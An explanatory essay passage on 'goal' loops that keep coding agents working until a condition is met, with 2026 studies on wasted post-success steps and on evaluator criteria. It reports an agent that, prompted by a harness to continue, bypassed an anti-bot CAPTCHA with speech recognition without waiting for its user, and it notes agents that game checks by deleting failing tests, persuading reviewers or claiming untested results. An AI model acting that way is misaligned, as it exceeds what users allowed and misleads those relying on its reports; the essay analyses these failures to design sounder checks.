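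Claude Code has a loop called "goal", which keeps the same conversation going. The user writes a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't met yet, Claude gets the reason and continues. The second model sees only the conversation, and Anthropic's documentation warns that it doesn't run commands or read files. It can therefore catch Claude claiming a test result without running the test, but it can't discover that a file Claude never opened is empty.

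Anthropic recommends stating a measurable result, how to prove it, and any restrictions on how Claude gets there. For the library, a user might require that all 40 error codes have explanations, that the full test command succeeds, and that Claude doesn't change the tests. The user can also add a limit such as 20 turns. If Claude replies for several turns without using tools, the harness ends the loop.

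OpenAI offers a similar command in Codex. Its guide, *Follow a goal*, tells users to name one objective and one stopping condition, and not to use the command for a list of unrelated jobs. According to the guide, Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the condition. This leaves more of the judgment to the agent doing the work than Claude Code's version does. Neither company's guide reports how many more tasks agents finish with the loop.

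Repeated attempts also give bad work more chances to get past a weak check. If each version of an unfinished program had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passed would be 41%. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because a fixed test will keep rejecting the same mistake. But an agent that changes its work or its arguments each time may eventually find a version that the check accepts.

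A loop can also push an agent past a point where it should have stopped. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra reached a test meant to keep out automated visitors and asked the user to complete it. In two harnesses, the run ended there and scored zero. The openJiuwen harness twice prompted the agent to continue with the original task. The agent then installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and completed the task. This raised the score, but many users would have preferred the agent to wait for them. A loop needs to let the agent report when a person has to make a decision.

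### The cost of carrying on

Extra checking can waste a lot of effort when the work is already correct. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined successful runs by coding agents using five models and found that, in its main settings, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after the first correct repair. Later edits sometimes broke that repair. Some of the later checking was reasonable, because the agents couldn't see the grader's tests and so couldn't know that the first repair was correct.

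Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied what agents do after seeing their own tests pass. They analysed about 6,000 runs, saved the code at each step and later scored it with hidden tests. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands on average. These extra commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, the model submitted the same code it had when the test passed in at least 80% of these cases.

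They then tried a rule that stops the agent once the same code has passed its tests twice. On 386 new runs in the first harness, this cut the cost by 23%, and the share of problems solved fell by one percentage point, though a loss of more than two points could not be ruled out. In the second harness, the agent changed its code after a passing test much more often, and stopping it early did more harm. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more than they repaired, so early stopping helped.

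A simple stopping rule based on test results can therefore save money, but how much it lowers quality depends on the model and harness. Yang and colleagues also tried asking the agent whether to stop, but this did not work.

Strict finish rules can also fail for trivial reasons. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a harness that required a completion marker succeeded on 40.8% of tasks, compared with 53.8% for one that stopped when the agent made no tool call. The first harness ended the session if the agent left out its report, and 22.7% of its runs ended this way. Most of these runs came from two of the tested setups, and the harnesses also gave different reporting instructions, so the marker alone doesn't explain the 13-point gap.

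Repeated reviews can also make the work worse. Anthropic's engineer noticed that designs tended to become more complex with each round of feedback, and he sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. Greenblatt's countermeasures also made his agents' output more bloated. Saving earlier versions prevents a later round from overwriting a better result.

An agent may also work on passing the check instead of doing the task. It can delete a failing test, write a more persuasive reply to the reviewer, or compare the wrong frames until the difference is zero. Keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them prevents only the deletion.

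### Checks for open-ended work

A program can often check whether an agent skipped part of a research report or a design, even though it can't decide whether the whole thing is good enough. If a user asks for five analyses, a program can confirm that there are five sets of results and that the agent ran the code behind them. If the task is to review 240 proofs, the transcript shows which files the agent opened.

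To judge quality, Anthropic's engineer replaced the question of whether a website was beautiful with four criteria: overall design, originality, technical execution and ease of use. He showed the evaluator scored examples to bring its judgments closer to his own. The scores improved over several rounds and then levelled off. The criteria and examples made the evaluator more consistent with his taste, which is useful if he is the customer, but this doesn't show that other people would agree with its judgments.

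The criteria described the best work as "museum quality", and this wording also pushed the designs towards a similar look. An agent that works towards written criteria may neglect whatever they leave out, so someone should occasionally judge the work without them.

The reviewer also needs to be able to observe what it is judging. Claude could click every button in the music program but couldn't hear the music, so its feedback on how the songs sounded was less useful. A person would have to listen to the songs, but that is still much less work than checking the whole program, especially if the reviewer has already found the buttons that do nothing.

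Developers could measure how well such a reviewer detects unfinished work by deliberately removing analyses from expert-approved reports, or replacing them with vague summaries, and counting how many of the gaps it notices. They would also have to check whether it accepts the untouched reports, because a reviewer that sent back every report would catch every gap.
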